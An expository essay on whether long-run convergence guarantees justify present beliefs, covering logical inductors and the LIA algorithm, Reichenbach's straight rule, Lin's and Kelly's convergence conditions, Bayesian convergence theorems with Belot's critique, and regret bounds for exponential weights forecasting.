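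The criterion doesn't measure how close today's prices are to their limits, either. Suppose a reasoner learned the limiting prices of some logical inductor from an oracle and posted them every day from day 1. These prices are not computable, so they don't officially form a market, but a trader could still exploit them. Let B₁, B₂, B₃, … be mutually exclusive sentences, each consistent with the axioms, with fixed prices of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A trader that buys about 2^(j/2) shares of Bⱼ on each day j spends less than $2.42 in total. Each Bⱼ is true in some open world, and in that world the trader owns 1,024 shares of it if j is 20 and 1,048,576 if j is 40, so the trader's highest possible net worth has no bound.

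The same idea works for any other fixed, coherent prices. On day n, the trader can hold 1/√t shares of Bⱼ, or j shares if that is fewer, where t is the combined price of Bⱼ, …, Bₙ. These holdings never cost more than $2 in total, and the trader can readjust them every day for free because the prices are fixed. A logical inductor's prices change, so readjusting can cost the trader money.

### No computable bound on the wait

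For each theorem A and margin e, there is a day after which a logical inductor always assigns A a probability above 1 − e. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations, no program can compute such a day for every A and e.

Their argument is that f would let us decide whether an arbitrary sentence A is provable, by running two searches side by side:

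1. Search for a proof of A. If one turns up, answer "provable".
2. Search for a whole number m and a day n later than f(A, 1/m) on which the price of A is at most 1 − 1/m. If they turn up, answer "not provable".

If A is provable, the first search succeeds and the second cannot, by the definition of f. If A is not provable, its limiting price is below $1 by non-dogmatism. Suppose the limit is 97 cents. With m = 10 the second search may find nothing, because the price may never fall to 90 cents. But with m = 50 it looks for a price of at most 98 cents, and from some day onwards every price is that low. So the procedure always stops with the right answer. Since no program can decide provability in arithmetic, f is not computable.

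Asking only for a rough bound doesn't help. Suppose f(A) were a day after which A, if it is a theorem, always costs more than 75 cents. For any sentence A, a program could wait for a day later than both f(A) and f(not A) on which A or "not A" costs 75 cents or less. Such a day must come, because the limiting prices of A and "not A" add up to $1. If A costs 75 cents or less that day, the program reports that A is not provable. Otherwise it reports that "not A" is not provable. Its report would always be correct.

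Let A be the sentence "this program reports that A is not provable". If the program does report this, the steps of its computation can be turned into a proof of A in arithmetic, so the report is wrong. If the program instead reports that "not A" is not provable, the steps can be turned into a proof that it did not make the first report. That is a proof of "not A", so this report is wrong too. Therefore even the rough bound is uncomputable.

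The reasoner who gives every sentence probability 1/2 until it finds a proof has the same problem, so the problem isn't specific to markets. However, that reasoner does have a simple bound that depends on the length of the shortest proof. The theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues excludes only bounds that a program can compute from the sentence and the margin, so it doesn't rule out bounds of this kind.

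### How the algorithm sets its prices

A more useful bound is implicit in the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues use to prove that logical inductors exist. This algorithm, LIA (for "logical induction algorithm"), has three parts named MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker sets prices that a single known trader can't beat. It first receives the trader's strategy for the day, which specifies an order for every possible set of prices. Suppose the strategy is to buy P(B) − P(A) shares of A and 1 − P(A) − P(B) shares of B, where a negative number means a sale. If MarketMaker sets both prices at 50 cents, both orders are zero and the trader can't win anything.

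To show that suitable prices always exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting them. The rule adds the number of shares the trader orders in each sentence to that sentence's price, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. Prices therefore rise when the trader buys and fall when it sells, unless they are already at the limit. Because the orders are continuous functions of the prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees a table of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, any shares the trader buys cost $1 and any it sells cost $0, so it can't profit from either.

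The exact prices may be irrational, so on day n MarketMaker searches through all tables of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader's orders for that day gain at most 2^(−n) dollars under every assignment of true and false to the sentences traded. For example, if the trader orders 1 − 2p² shares of a sentence with price p, the exact solution is p = 1/√2, or about 70.71 cents. At 70 cents the trader buys 0.02 shares and can gain at most 0.6 cents, which is acceptable up to day 7. A price of 70.7 cents is acceptable up to day 13. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, the trader's total gain always stays below $1.

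MarketMaker checks all truth assignments, including impossible ones, and uses no theorems, so knowledge of logic has to enter through another part of the algorithm.

Budgeter prevents a trader from losing more than a budget of b dollars in any open world. Suppose the budget is $1 and the trader has already lost 60 cents in some open world, which leaves it 40 cents there. If today's order could lose another 80 cents in that world, Budgeter cuts the whole order in half. If a trader has lost its entire budget in some world that was open at the time, Budgeter cancels all of that trader's later orders. Budgeter doesn't change the orders of a trader whose losses always stay below b.

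The deductive process determines which worlds are open, which in turn determines how much each trader can still afford to lose. A trader that has bought theorems can place larger orders once the worlds in which it was losing have closed, while a trader that has bet against theorems runs out of money. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this requires little information. If we replaced every sentence that isn't built from others with a serial number, the deductive process would supply only statements such as "number 8517 is false".

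TradingFirm combines all efficiently computable traders into one. No program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. Each pair defines a trader that, on day n, runs the program for at most as many steps as the polynomial allows and makes no trade if the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list.

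The firm admits trader k on day k and runs a separate copy of it for each budget b = 1, 2, 3, …. It multiplies the orders of the copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds the results. The sum over budgets has infinitely many terms, but the firm can compute it because on any given day all sufficiently large budgets leave the trader's orders unchanged.

Each day, LIA then runs TradingFirm to compute a combined strategy and MarketMaker to find prices at which this strategy gains almost nothing. If some efficiently computable trader exploited these prices, one of its budgeted copies would too. The combined strategy includes a fixed fraction of that copy's trades and can lose only a limited amount on all the others, so it would also make unlimited money. MarketMaker prevents this, so no efficiently computable trader exploits LIA.

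### A bound on each trader's winnings

The lemmas in this proof also give a bound with numbers in it, although Garrabrant and colleagues don't state it. Let F be the firm's total gain on some day in some open world, and let G be the gain of trader k with budget b on the same day in the same world. MarketMaker keeps F below 1. The firm's copies can together lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2. Therefore:

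- 1 > F ≥ 2^(−k−b) × G − 2
- G < 3 × 2^(k+b)

This bound holds on every day, so it is a finite-time guarantee. With k = 100 and b = 1, the trader can win at most about $7.6 × 10^30. If each winning trade earns 10 cents, the trader would reach that limit after about 7.6 × 10^31 trades, which would take about 2 × 10^29 years at one trade a day.

Suppose trader 100 waits until the deductive process has listed a particular theorem. It then buys a full share on any day the theorem costs 90 cents or less, and a smaller fraction as the price rises towards 95 cents. It risks nothing and makes at least 10 cents on every day the price is 90 cents or less. Once the trader has joined the firm and the theorem has been listed, there can be at most about 7.6 × 10^31 such days. This bound doesn't conflict with the theorem about uncomputable waiting times, because it doesn't limit when those days occur, and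 the last of them could come after day 10^100.

The bound also depends on the algorithm. We can replace LIA's prices for the first 10^40 days with ones that let this trader win 10 cents a day. The result is still a logical inductor, by closure under finite perturbations, but the trader now wins about $10^39.

A limit on the number of winning trades means little for sentences judged on the day they come up, because even a modest number of wins can take a very long time. In the earlier example with slow proofs, the trader's second win comes only on day 2^1024.

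Part of the bound's size comes from the weights 2^(−k), which the proof uses for convenience. The argument works for any positive, computable weights that add up to 1 over all traders. If trader k instead has the weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the firm's maximum loss is still $2, and the bound becomes G < 3k(k + 1) × 2^b. For a budget of $1, the limits are as follows.

| Trader's place k on the list | Limit with weights 2^(−k) | Limit with weights 1/(k(k + 1)) |
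|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | $12 |
| 10 | $6,144 | $660 |
| 100 | $7.6 × 10^30 | $60,600 |
| 1,000 | $6.4 × 10^301 | $6,006,000 |

With the new weights, trader 100 can make at most 606,000 winning trades of 10 cents each, which would take about 1,660 years at one a day.

Place 100 is unrealistically early. There are 126 binary strings of one to six digits, so if the list goes through programs in order of length, the first 100 all have at most six digits. Pairing programs with polynomials pushes most of them even further back. A program of 100 binary digits, about as long as a dozen letters of text, comes after roughly 10^30 others, so the firm doesn't admit it until about day 10^30. With the original weights, the limit on its winnings is a number with more than 10^29 digits. The new weights reduce the limit to about $10^61, which is far better but still useless in practice.

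### The work behind each day's prices

The firm could admit traders sooner, for instance by including the first 2^n traders on day n instead of the first n, and the proof would still work. The program of 100 binary digits would then join on about day 100, but by that day the firm would be running about 10^30 traders, so each day would take far more computation.

Garrabrant and colleagues expect every logical inductor to have some trade-off between its running time per day and how fast its prices converge, but they leave the exact trade-off as an open problem. They also don't state a running time for LIA, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers.

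We can still see that the running time is enormous. The traders' time limits include n², n³ and every higher power of n, so the firm's work eventually exceeds any fixed polynomial. MarketMaker's search is also slow. If the firm trades 20 sentences and MarketMaker tries only prices in whole cents, there are 101^20, or about 1.2 × 10^40, possible tables of prices. At a billion tables a second, trying them all would take about 4 × 10^23 years. MarketMaker also has to check each table against up to 1,048,576 truth assignments. On later days, the firm trades more sentences and the prices may have to be more precise.

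A better search might find the prices faster, but no logical inductor over arithmetic can run in polynomial time. To see why, let Cₙ be the sentence "the price of Cₙ on day n is below 50 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues note that anyone with enough computing power to work out that price can easily tell whether Cₙ is true. If the market's program ran in polynomial time, a trader could run it too, compute the price before placing its order, and so determine whether Cₙ was true.

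- If the price is below 50 cents, Cₙ is true. The trader buys a share and makes more than 50 cents.
- If the price is 50 cents or more, Cₙ is false. The trader sells a share and makes at least 50 cents.

The continuity condition, which normally protects the market from sentences like this one, doesn't help here. The trader calculates what to do and then orders a fixed number of shares. This order is a continuous function of the prices because it doesn't depend on them. To limit its risk, the trader waits for the deductive process to settle each sentence before it bets on another. It still wins at least 50 cents infinitely often, so it exploits the market.

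The argument works even if the market's program is fast only on some days. The trader can run the program for n² or n^100 steps and bet only if it finishes. So for every fixed power of n, a logical inductor must take more steps than that on all but finitely many days. It has to compute more than any trader it resists, because otherwise one of them could predict its prices.

A convergence rate measured in days means little by itself, because days can contain very different amounts of work. Suppose we build a faster market that posts on day n the prices that LIA would post on day 2ⁿ, and we speed up the deductive process in the same way. The new market is also a logical inductor, because any trader that exploited it could exploit LIA by trading only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If LIA's price for some theorem is accurate from day 1,000,000 onwards, the new market's price is accurate from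 day 20. This saves no computing time, because day 20 now includes all the work that LIA needs to produce its prices for day 1,048,576.

### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm, LIA, as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and its runtime as "abysmal". They also point out that it can't be directed at a particular question, so someone who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture can't make it spend its time on related sentences. LIA has no way of choosing what to work on next, and it finds useful patterns only by going through all possible traders.

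In defence of logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues say it should be compared with Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting sequences of observations that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff's method considers every computable hypothesis about the sequence, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. No computer can run it, but they argue that its basic idea of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning, where methods that combine many predictors often work well. They hope logical induction will prove useful in the same way.

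The two methods have a similar structure, but only LIA is computable. Its traders also have an easier task than the experts in Solomonoff's method, which have to predict the observations. A trader only has to detect a mistake in the current prices, and it can often do this without using the meaning of the sentences. Many traders that each check for one simple pattern can therefore produce prices that fit all of those patterns.

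But the comparison gives no reason to trust LIA's prices on a particular day. Solomonoff's method has inspired practical methods, but it also has a bound on its total prediction error, which the logical induction criterion does not provide. The reputation of those practical methods also rests on tests with real data. In 2016, such a test of logical induction had only been proposed. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested choosing a narrow subject, using only traders that run in constant or linear time, and replacing the brute-force search for prices with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess in many small steps. They said it was an empirical question whether the result would learn logical patterns well.

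Restricting the traders would reduce the computation the market needs, since it would no longer have to outcompute every polynomial-time strategy, but it would also weaken the guarantees. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that a market built from linear-time traders would lack some of the properties they prove. For example, the proof of provability induction uses a trader that writes down the day's sentence before buying it. If writing down the nth sentence takes n² steps, a linear-time trader can't do this, so the proof no longer shows that the market will learn the pattern.

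## Whether success in the long run is a reason to trust a method now

Philosophers have long judged methods of reasoning by where those methods end up. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, calls this tradition convergentism and traces it to C. S. Peirce. Convergentists assess a method by its ability to converge to the truth across a range of possible scenarios. A short argument seems to show that such a standard can't help anyone decide what to believe today:

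1. If a method meets a limit standard, so does every method that differs from it only up to some finite time.
2. Anyone who acts on a belief holds that belief at a finite time.
3. So a limit standard alone never favours one present belief over another.

The conclusion follows because a good method still meets the standard if we replace today's recommendation with any other and leave the method unchanged from tomorrow on. Similarly, a logical inductor with altered early prices is still a logical inductor. The problem is much older than logical induction, and philosophers first argued about it in connection with a very simple rule.

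### Reichenbach's rule and its rivals

Hans Reichenbach wanted to defend induction without assuming that the future will resemble the past. His straight rule takes the frequency observed so far as its estimate of the limiting frequency. For a coin that lands heads on m of its first n tosses, the estimate is m/n. The limiting frequency is the number, if there is one, that m/n approaches as n grows, so the rule's estimates converge to it by definition whenever it exists. If it doesn't exist, no rule can find it. The straight rule therefore succeeds if any rule does.

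Suppose a coin lands heads 3 times in 4 tosses. The straight rule estimates the probability of heads as m/n, where m is the number of heads and n the number of tosses, which gives 0.75. A rival rule gives 0.01 until the millionth toss, regardless of the results, and m/n from then on. Laplace's rule of succession gives (m + 1)/(n + 2). If 75% of the later tosses also land heads, the estimates are as follows.

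| Tosses | Straight rule | Rival | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.010 | 0.667 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.010 | 0.745 |
| 999,999 | 0.750 | 0.010 | 0.750 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

All three converge to the limiting frequency whenever there is one, so Reichenbach's defence works equally well for each of them. But someone who used the rival's estimate as her price for the next toss would charge 1 cent for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. She would lose an average of 74 cents a toss, or about $740,000 before the millionth toss. She couldn't use the defence to foresee this loss, because four tosses are compatible with every limiting frequency from 0 to 1.

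Wesley Salmon's *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* (1957) describes the problem as justifying a choice among the many possible inductive rules. His *On vindicating induction* (1963) tries to exclude the rivals with two further conditions. The normalizing conditions require estimates for exclusive and exhaustive outcomes to be at least 0 and to add up to 1. A rule that gives every outcome 0.01 before the millionth toss fails, because the estimates for heads and tails then add up to 0.02. The criterion of linguistic invariance requires a rule to give the same estimate when we describe the same evidence in different words. Laplace's rule can violate this criterion, because its estimate for k possible outcomes is (m + 1)/(n + k). If we count "tails, near the window" and "tails, near the door" as two outcomes, its estimate for heads after 3 heads in 4 tosses drops from 4/6 to 4/7. The straight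 rule gives 3/4 either way.

But a rival can pass the normalizing test by giving heads 0.01 and tails 0.99. To exclude it, we have to require that a rule treat all outcomes alike, which has nothing to do with convergence. A puzzle due to Nelson Goodman suggests that the straight rule itself violates linguistic invariance. Call a toss a "hail" if it is one of the first four and lands heads, or comes later and lands tails. Three of the first four tosses are hails, so the straight rule gives hails a limiting frequency of 0.75. This implies a limiting frequency of 0.25 for heads, but the same rule has just estimated 0.75. Salmon responded by restricting the predicates to which the rule applies. He may have been right to, but then we are using the restriction to choose between the estimates, when convergence was supposed to justify that choice. In a later essay, *Hans Reichenbach's vindication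 of induction*, he acknowledged that Reichenbach's arguments had not persuaded most other philosophers.

Another natural condition is that a rule converge quickly, and the philosopher Cory Juhl examines what follows from requiring this. But the straight rule isn't faster than its rival on every sequence. Suppose the coin lands heads 3 times in the first 4 tosses and then only once in every hundred. The straight rule needs about 3,000 tosses before its estimate stays within 0.001 of the limiting frequency, while the rival is that close from the first toss. Most of us would consider such a sequence unlikely, but Reichenbach was trying to avoid assumptions about which sequences are likely.

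### Choosing a method rather than a belief

A convergentist can reply that we choose methods as well as individual beliefs, for instance when we write a program that will keep running after we stop watching it. A limit standard does exclude some methods. The rule that gives 0.01 forever fails on every coin whose limiting frequency isn't 0.01. The rule that gives 1 − m/n, where m/n is the observed frequency, converges to 0.25 on a coin whose limiting frequency is 0.75.

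The reply doesn't require anyone to live forever, either. Lin's *Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (2022) explains that an infinite sequence of data represents only what the inquirer would see if her inquiry continued. Whether a method would converge on that sequence is a fact about the method now, much as a bridge can be too weak for a lorry that never crosses it.

I think this reply is correct, but it doesn't help with the next bet. The rule that gives 0.01 forever fails the standard and the rival that gives 0.01 until the millionth toss passes, but both give the same estimate after four tosses. The first rule fails only because of what it does later, so its user has a reason to replace it eventually but no reason to change her estimate today. The later failure is still worth knowing about if a program will run indefinitely.

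### Conditions on how a method converges

The first premise is the weaker part of the argument. Early changes are harmless under a standard that depends only on the limit, but they can matter if the standard also depends on how the method gets there.

Kevin Kelly, a philosopher who works on formal learning theory, proposed that a method should change its mind as rarely as possible. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) presents his idea as a form of Ockham's razor that treats a method as needlessly complex if it changes its mind unnecessarily. Suppose an inquirer wants to know whether all ravens are black, and will eventually see a nonblack raven if there is one. One method outputs "yes" until a nonblack raven turns up and "no" from then on, so it changes its mind at most once. A variant outputs "no" for the first three black ravens and then follows the original method.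 It also converges to the truth in every case, but if the first four ravens are black and the fifth is white, it changes its mind twice, from "no" to "yes" and back to "no". Kelly's condition therefore excludes the variant, even though the two methods differ only on the first three ravens.

Lin considers a harder problem that includes what he calls Cartesian scenarios, in which a nonblack raven exists but always stays out of the inquirer's sight. No evidence distinguishes a Cartesian scenario from a world in which all ravens are black, so a method that converges to the truth in one must fail in the other, and no method can converge in every possible world. Even in the easier problem, no method can converge uniformly, by one fixed sample size for all worlds, because the first nonblack raven can appear arbitrarily late.

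Formal learning theorists had mostly stopped at this point. Lin argues that they should instead look for the best kind of convergence that is achievable, and he combines three conditions:

- **Almost everywhere.** For each answer, the method converges to the truth in all worlds where that answer is true, except for a negligible set. A set is negligible if every finite record of data compatible with the answer has a longer extension that rules out every world in the set.
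- **Maximal domain.** No other method converges in all the same worlds and in some others too.
- **Stability.** Once the method outputs the true answer, it never drops it.

The method that outputs "yes" until a nonblack raven appears satisfies all three. It fails only in Cartesian scenarios, which are negligible among the worlds where the answer is "no", because a white raven could follow any record of black ravens.

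Suppose a method outputs "no" after three black ravens. If it never switched to "yes" on any longer record of black ravens, it would fail in every all-black world that starts this way, and those worlds aren't negligible. So some longer record of black ravens must lead it to output "yes". But the next raven after that record could be white, in which case "no" was true all along and the method dropped a true answer. The method is therefore unstable, so Lin's conditions forbid concluding "no" from three black ravens.

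Lin's argument constrains what an inquirer can believe now, using only conditions on convergence. It rules out believing "no", but it doesn't settle when the inquirer should start believing "yes". A method can suspend judgment for the first million ravens and then proceed as before. It converges in the same worlds and is just as stable, so it meets all three conditions too.

The argument also assumes that these kinds of convergence are worth having, which Lin states as a premise. A doubter can point out that an inquirer in a Cartesian scenario will believe a falsehood forever, and that it's little comfort to her that such scenarios are topologically negligible. Lin adds that his definition of a problem is too narrow for statistical hypotheses, so we can't use his result to choose between estimates of 0.75 and 0.01 for the coin.

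### What Bayesian agents can expect

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the ways the evidence might go, and updates it by conditioning on what she sees. Suppose she watches a sequence of 0s and 1s and considers a hypothesis H about the whole sequence. A theorem that goes back to Paul Lévy and Joseph Doob covers her case:

- With probability 1 according to her prior, her probability for H given the first n bits tends to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false.

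In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a related theorem about two agents whose priors give probability 0 to exactly the same events. Each agent is certain that their probabilities for future events will grow arbitrarily close as they share more evidence. Gaifman and Snir proved results of both kinds for sentences in a language that includes arithmetic. Leonard Savage hoped that such theorems would explain scientific objectivity. According to *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, he saw objectivity as agreement about the truth that comes from shared evidence, and his theorem gives conditions under which investigators can be almost certain in advance that they will reach such agreement.

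These theorems give no rate of convergence, a common complaint that philosophers associate with John Earman. A small example shows why they can't. Suppose an agent gives probability w to "every toss will land heads" and 1 − w to "the coin is fair". After n heads in a row, the odds on "every toss will land heads" are w × 2^n to 1 − w.

| Prior probability w | Heads needed for a probability above 99% |
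|---|---|
| 1/2 | 7 |
| 10^(−12) | 47 |
| 2^(−1,000,000) | 1,000,007 |

Both theorems apply to all three agents, who agree about which events have probability 0. The last agent is the Bayesian version of the rule that gives 0.01 until the millionth toss. Each agent can work out her own waiting time from the formula, but a theorem that covers every w can't give a single bound that holds for all of them.

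Evidence may also fail to change the prior odds between two possibilities. In Lin's harder raven problem, an agent who sees only black ravens ends up with odds on "all ravens are black" equal to her prior odds on the all-black world against its Cartesian twin, where some ravens are nonblack but she never sees one. If those prior odds were 3 to 1, her probability that all ravens are black tends to 0.75. If she gave the all-black world probability 0 and its twin a positive probability, she is certain from the start that there is a nonblack raven. No number of black ravens will change her mind, even though she satisfies the probability axioms throughout. Lin therefore proposes that Bayesians also judge priors by whether they achieve the best kind of convergence possible for the problem.

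### Belot's charge of arrogance

The phrase "with probability 1" refers to the agent's own prior. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argues that the theorem therefore requires a kind of arrogance, because a Bayesian has to be certain that she will succeed even at tasks where failure is, in another sense, typical.

Suppose the agent must decide whether a sequence contains only finitely many 1s. She gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that a fair coin generates the bits, in which case there will almost certainly be infinitely many 1s. The other 1/2 goes to sequences that begin with k fair tosses and contain only 0s after that, where k = 0, 1, 2, … has probability 2^(−k−1). After n bits, let L be the position of the last 1, or 0 if there hasn't been one. Her odds on "finitely many" are then

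- (2/3) × 2^(n − 2L) + (1/3) × 2^(−n) to 1.

So once she has seen a 1, she favours "finitely many" exactly when n is greater than 2L, that is, when the current run of 0s is longer than the part of the sequence up to and including the last 1. Suppose she sees a sequence with 1s at positions 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

| Bits seen | Position of last 1 | Probability of "finitely many 1s" |
|---|---|---|
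| 10 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.400 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 99 | 10 | 1 − 2.5 × 10^(−24) |
| 100 | 100 | 8 × 10^(−31) |

The right answer is "infinitely many". From the second 1 onwards, she becomes almost certain of the wrong answer before each new 1 and changes her mind when it arrives, and this cycle never ends. Belot says such a sequence "flummoxes" the prior.

Belot proves that these sequences are typical in the topological sense, and illustrates this with a game. Two players take turns extending a finite string of bits, each adding as many as they like. A set of sequences is "meagre", or negligibly small, exactly when the second player can always keep the resulting infinite sequence out of it. To make the agent fail, the second player adds enough 0s on each turn to push the agent's probability above 1/2, and then a single 1 to bring it down again. The first player can't stop her,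 so the set of sequences on which this agent succeeds is meagre. Belot shows that the same happens for many questions of this kind whenever the prior is open-minded, meaning that no finite amount of data can settle for good which side of 1/2 the agent will be on.

Yet the agent is certain that she will succeed, and for this prior she can give a rate. A short calculation shows that she assigns a probability of less than 2 × 10^(−15) to being on the wrong side of 1/2 at any time from bit 100 onwards. This finite-time guarantee is very good if her prior is a reasonable guide to the sequence. It is consistent with Belot's theorem because she measures the size of the set of failures by its probability, whereas Belot's typicality is topological, as *Pride and Probability* (2024) emphasises.

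Jessi Cisewski and her co-authors argue in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that Belot's topological conditions are self-defeating. In the same game, a player can add 0s until fewer than 1% of the bits are 1s, then add 1s until they make up more than 99%, and do this on every turn. The observed frequency therefore never settles down for a topologically typical sequence. An agent who gave probability 1 to every topologically typical property would have to be certain that there is no limiting frequency for the straight rule to converge to, which is hardly modest. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, object that this version of the argument relies on conditions that are too strong and that Belot doesn't endorse. The weaker complaint is only that an agent should be permitted some doubt about whether she will converge.

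Adam Elga's *Bayesian Humility* drops countable additivity, the axiom that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. The convergence theorem needs this axiom, so on Elga's view an agent without it can rationally doubt that she will converge to the truth. Dropping it may have a serious drawback. *Deceptive Credences* (2020), by Ruobin Gong and colleagues, shows that the "modest" probabilities proposed by Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart allow an agent to converge to certainty in a falsehood. Simon Huttegger's *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* instead uses a nonstandard theory of probability, with arbitrarily small and large numbers, to allow modesty about convergence in the limit.

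Belot's paper also gives a simpler reason, which doesn't depend on topology, not to treat an agent's certainty of success as evidence that her method is reliable. An agent who starts out certain that a coin's chance of landing heads is one-third is also certain that she will converge to the truth about it. She is right only if the chance is one-third. The convergence theorem applies to her as it does to everyone else, so it can't be a reason to trust her prior. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* makes the general point that such results apply only if the assumptions built into the prior hold.

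### Computable Bayesians and their rates

The classical theorem also doesn't identify the sequences on which an agent fails. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) identifies them for agents with computable priors. Mercier and colleagues place this paper in a wider project of computable Bayesianism, alongside papers by Francesca Zaffora Blando alone and by Josiah Lopez-Wild.

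Their results concern quantities that the agent tries to estimate from the bits she has seen. One class consists of the nonnegative quantities that a program can approximate from below and whose average under the prior is computable. For example, under the fair-coin prior, this class includes the quantity that equals 1 if, for some n of at least 10, the n bits starting at position n are all 1s, and equals 0 otherwise. A program can discover that the value is 1 by finding such a run, but no finite amount of data proves that it is 0.

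A sequence is Schnorr random, relative to the prior, if every quantity in this class has a finite value on it. A quantity with a computable average can be infinite only on sequences that are very unusual under the prior. Huttegger and colleagues prove that the agent's estimates of these quantities all converge to their true values on every Schnorr random sequence, and that on every other sequence at least one estimate does not.

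They regard this as an answer to Belot, since the failures are no longer an arbitrary set of probability 0. An agent can fail only on sequences that effective tests show to be atypical according to her own prior. For example, the sequence with 1s at positions 1, 10, 100 and so on isn't random relative to the prior in the earlier example, because a short program prints it and the prior gives it probability 0. But this still uses the prior to assess its own success, which is what Belot objects to. Someone who shares that objection now has a much better description of the failures, but no independent reason to expect that they won't happen.

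Huttegger and colleagues define a rate as a function that gives, for each margin e, a number of observations after which the estimate stays within e of the truth. They prove that for every Schnorr random sequence and every quantity in the class, some program with access to the sequence's bits can compute a rate. A sequence is "computably dominated" if every function that a program can compute from its bits eventually stays below some function computable without them. If a Schnorr random sequence has this property, there is a rate that a program can compute without access to the bits. But under the fair-coin prior, the computably dominated sequences have total probability 0. Whether the remaining Schnorr random sequences have computable rates is an open question.

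Even where a computable rate exists, the agent may have no way of knowing which function it is. Suppose a single program could read finitely many bits of any random sequence and output a time at which the agent's probability for the run of 1s would be within 1% of the truth. On a sequence without the run, her probability at that time would have to be below 1%. But another random sequence starts with the same bits and contains the run later. On that sequence, the program would output the same time and her probability would be just as low, but the truth would be 1. So the right program depends on the sequence, most of which she hasn't seen.

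For a wider class of quantities, averages must be finite but need not be computable. Estimates of these quantities still converge on "density random" sequences, a more demanding kind of random sequence, at least under a mild condition on how large the quantities can get. But Huttegger and colleagues prove that for some computable priors, every density random sequence has such a quantity whose estimate converges to the truth without any computable rate. The proof encodes the halting problem in the rate of convergence, and they compare the result's role in induction to that of Gödel's theorems in deduction.

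## Regret and calibration bounds that hold at every step

An explicit bound on a forecaster's error can hold at every step if it compares her with a fixed list of other forecasters instead of with the truth. Such bounds, called regret bounds, hold for every sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent picks to make her forecasts inaccurate, whereas the convergence theorems for Bayesian agents cover only data that are typical according to the agent's own prior.

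### The exponential weights rule

Suppose N experts each state a probability of rain every day, and a forecaster combines their advice into her own probability. The experts can be people, programs or fixed rules, and none of them has to be accurate. The loss of a forecast is its distance from the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so a forecast of 70% has a loss of 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't. The forecaster's regret after T days is her total loss minus that of the expert with the lowest total loss over those days.

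A forecaster using the exponential weights rule gives each expert the weight e^(−ηL), where L is the expert's total loss so far and η is the learning rate, a positive number she chooses. She then announces the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. With η = 0.074, an expert whose total loss is 10 higher than another's has 48% of the other's weight, and one whose loss is 100 higher has 0.06%.

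The core of the proof appears in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012). Let F be the forecaster's total loss after T days and B the best expert's.

1. Every expert starts with weight 1, so the total weight starts at N. After T days it is at least e^(−ηB), because the best expert alone still has that much.
2. If the weighted average of the experts' losses on some day is a, that day multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηa + η²/8). This follows from Hoeffding's lemma, an inequality about quantities that stay between fixed limits, here 0 and 1.
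3. The forecaster's own loss that day is at most a, because the distance from an average forecast to the outcome never exceeds the average distance. After T days the total weight is therefore at most N × e^(−ηF + η²T/8).
4. So e^(−ηB) ≤ N × e^(−ηF + η²T/8). Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives F − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms on the right equal, so the regret is at most √((T ln N)/2). With 1,000 experts and 10,000 days, the bound is about 186, or less than 0.02 a day.

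| Days T | Bound for 1,000 experts | Per day | Bound for 2^100 experts | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.6 | 0.186 | 58.9 | 0.589 |
| 10,000 | 186 | 0.019 | 589 | 0.059 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,858 | 0.002 | 5,887 | 0.006 |

No rule can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. Suppose a fair coin decides whether it rains each day, and one expert always forecasts 0% while the other always forecasts 100%. Any forecaster loses 0.5 a day on average, or 5,000 in 10,000 days. The expert who turns out to do better loses about 4,960 on average. Every forecaster therefore has an expected regret of about 40, compared with the upper bound of 59 for two experts.

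The forecaster must know T in advance to set η. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, removes this requirement by using the learning rate √(4 ln N / t) on day t. The regret is then at most √(n ln N) after n days, for every n. In the example with 1,000 experts, this raises the bound after 10,000 days from 186 to 263. *Online mirror descent and dual averaging* (2020) proves the same bound for several related algorithms and shows that it is tight for one of them when there are two experts.

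### Programs as experts

A regret bound guarantees a low loss only if at least one expert on the list has a low loss. If all 1,000 experts lose 0.5 a day, a forecaster who loses 0.51 a day satisfies the bound. An obvious remedy is to make the list so long that it must contain a good expert, for instance by including every 100-bit program.

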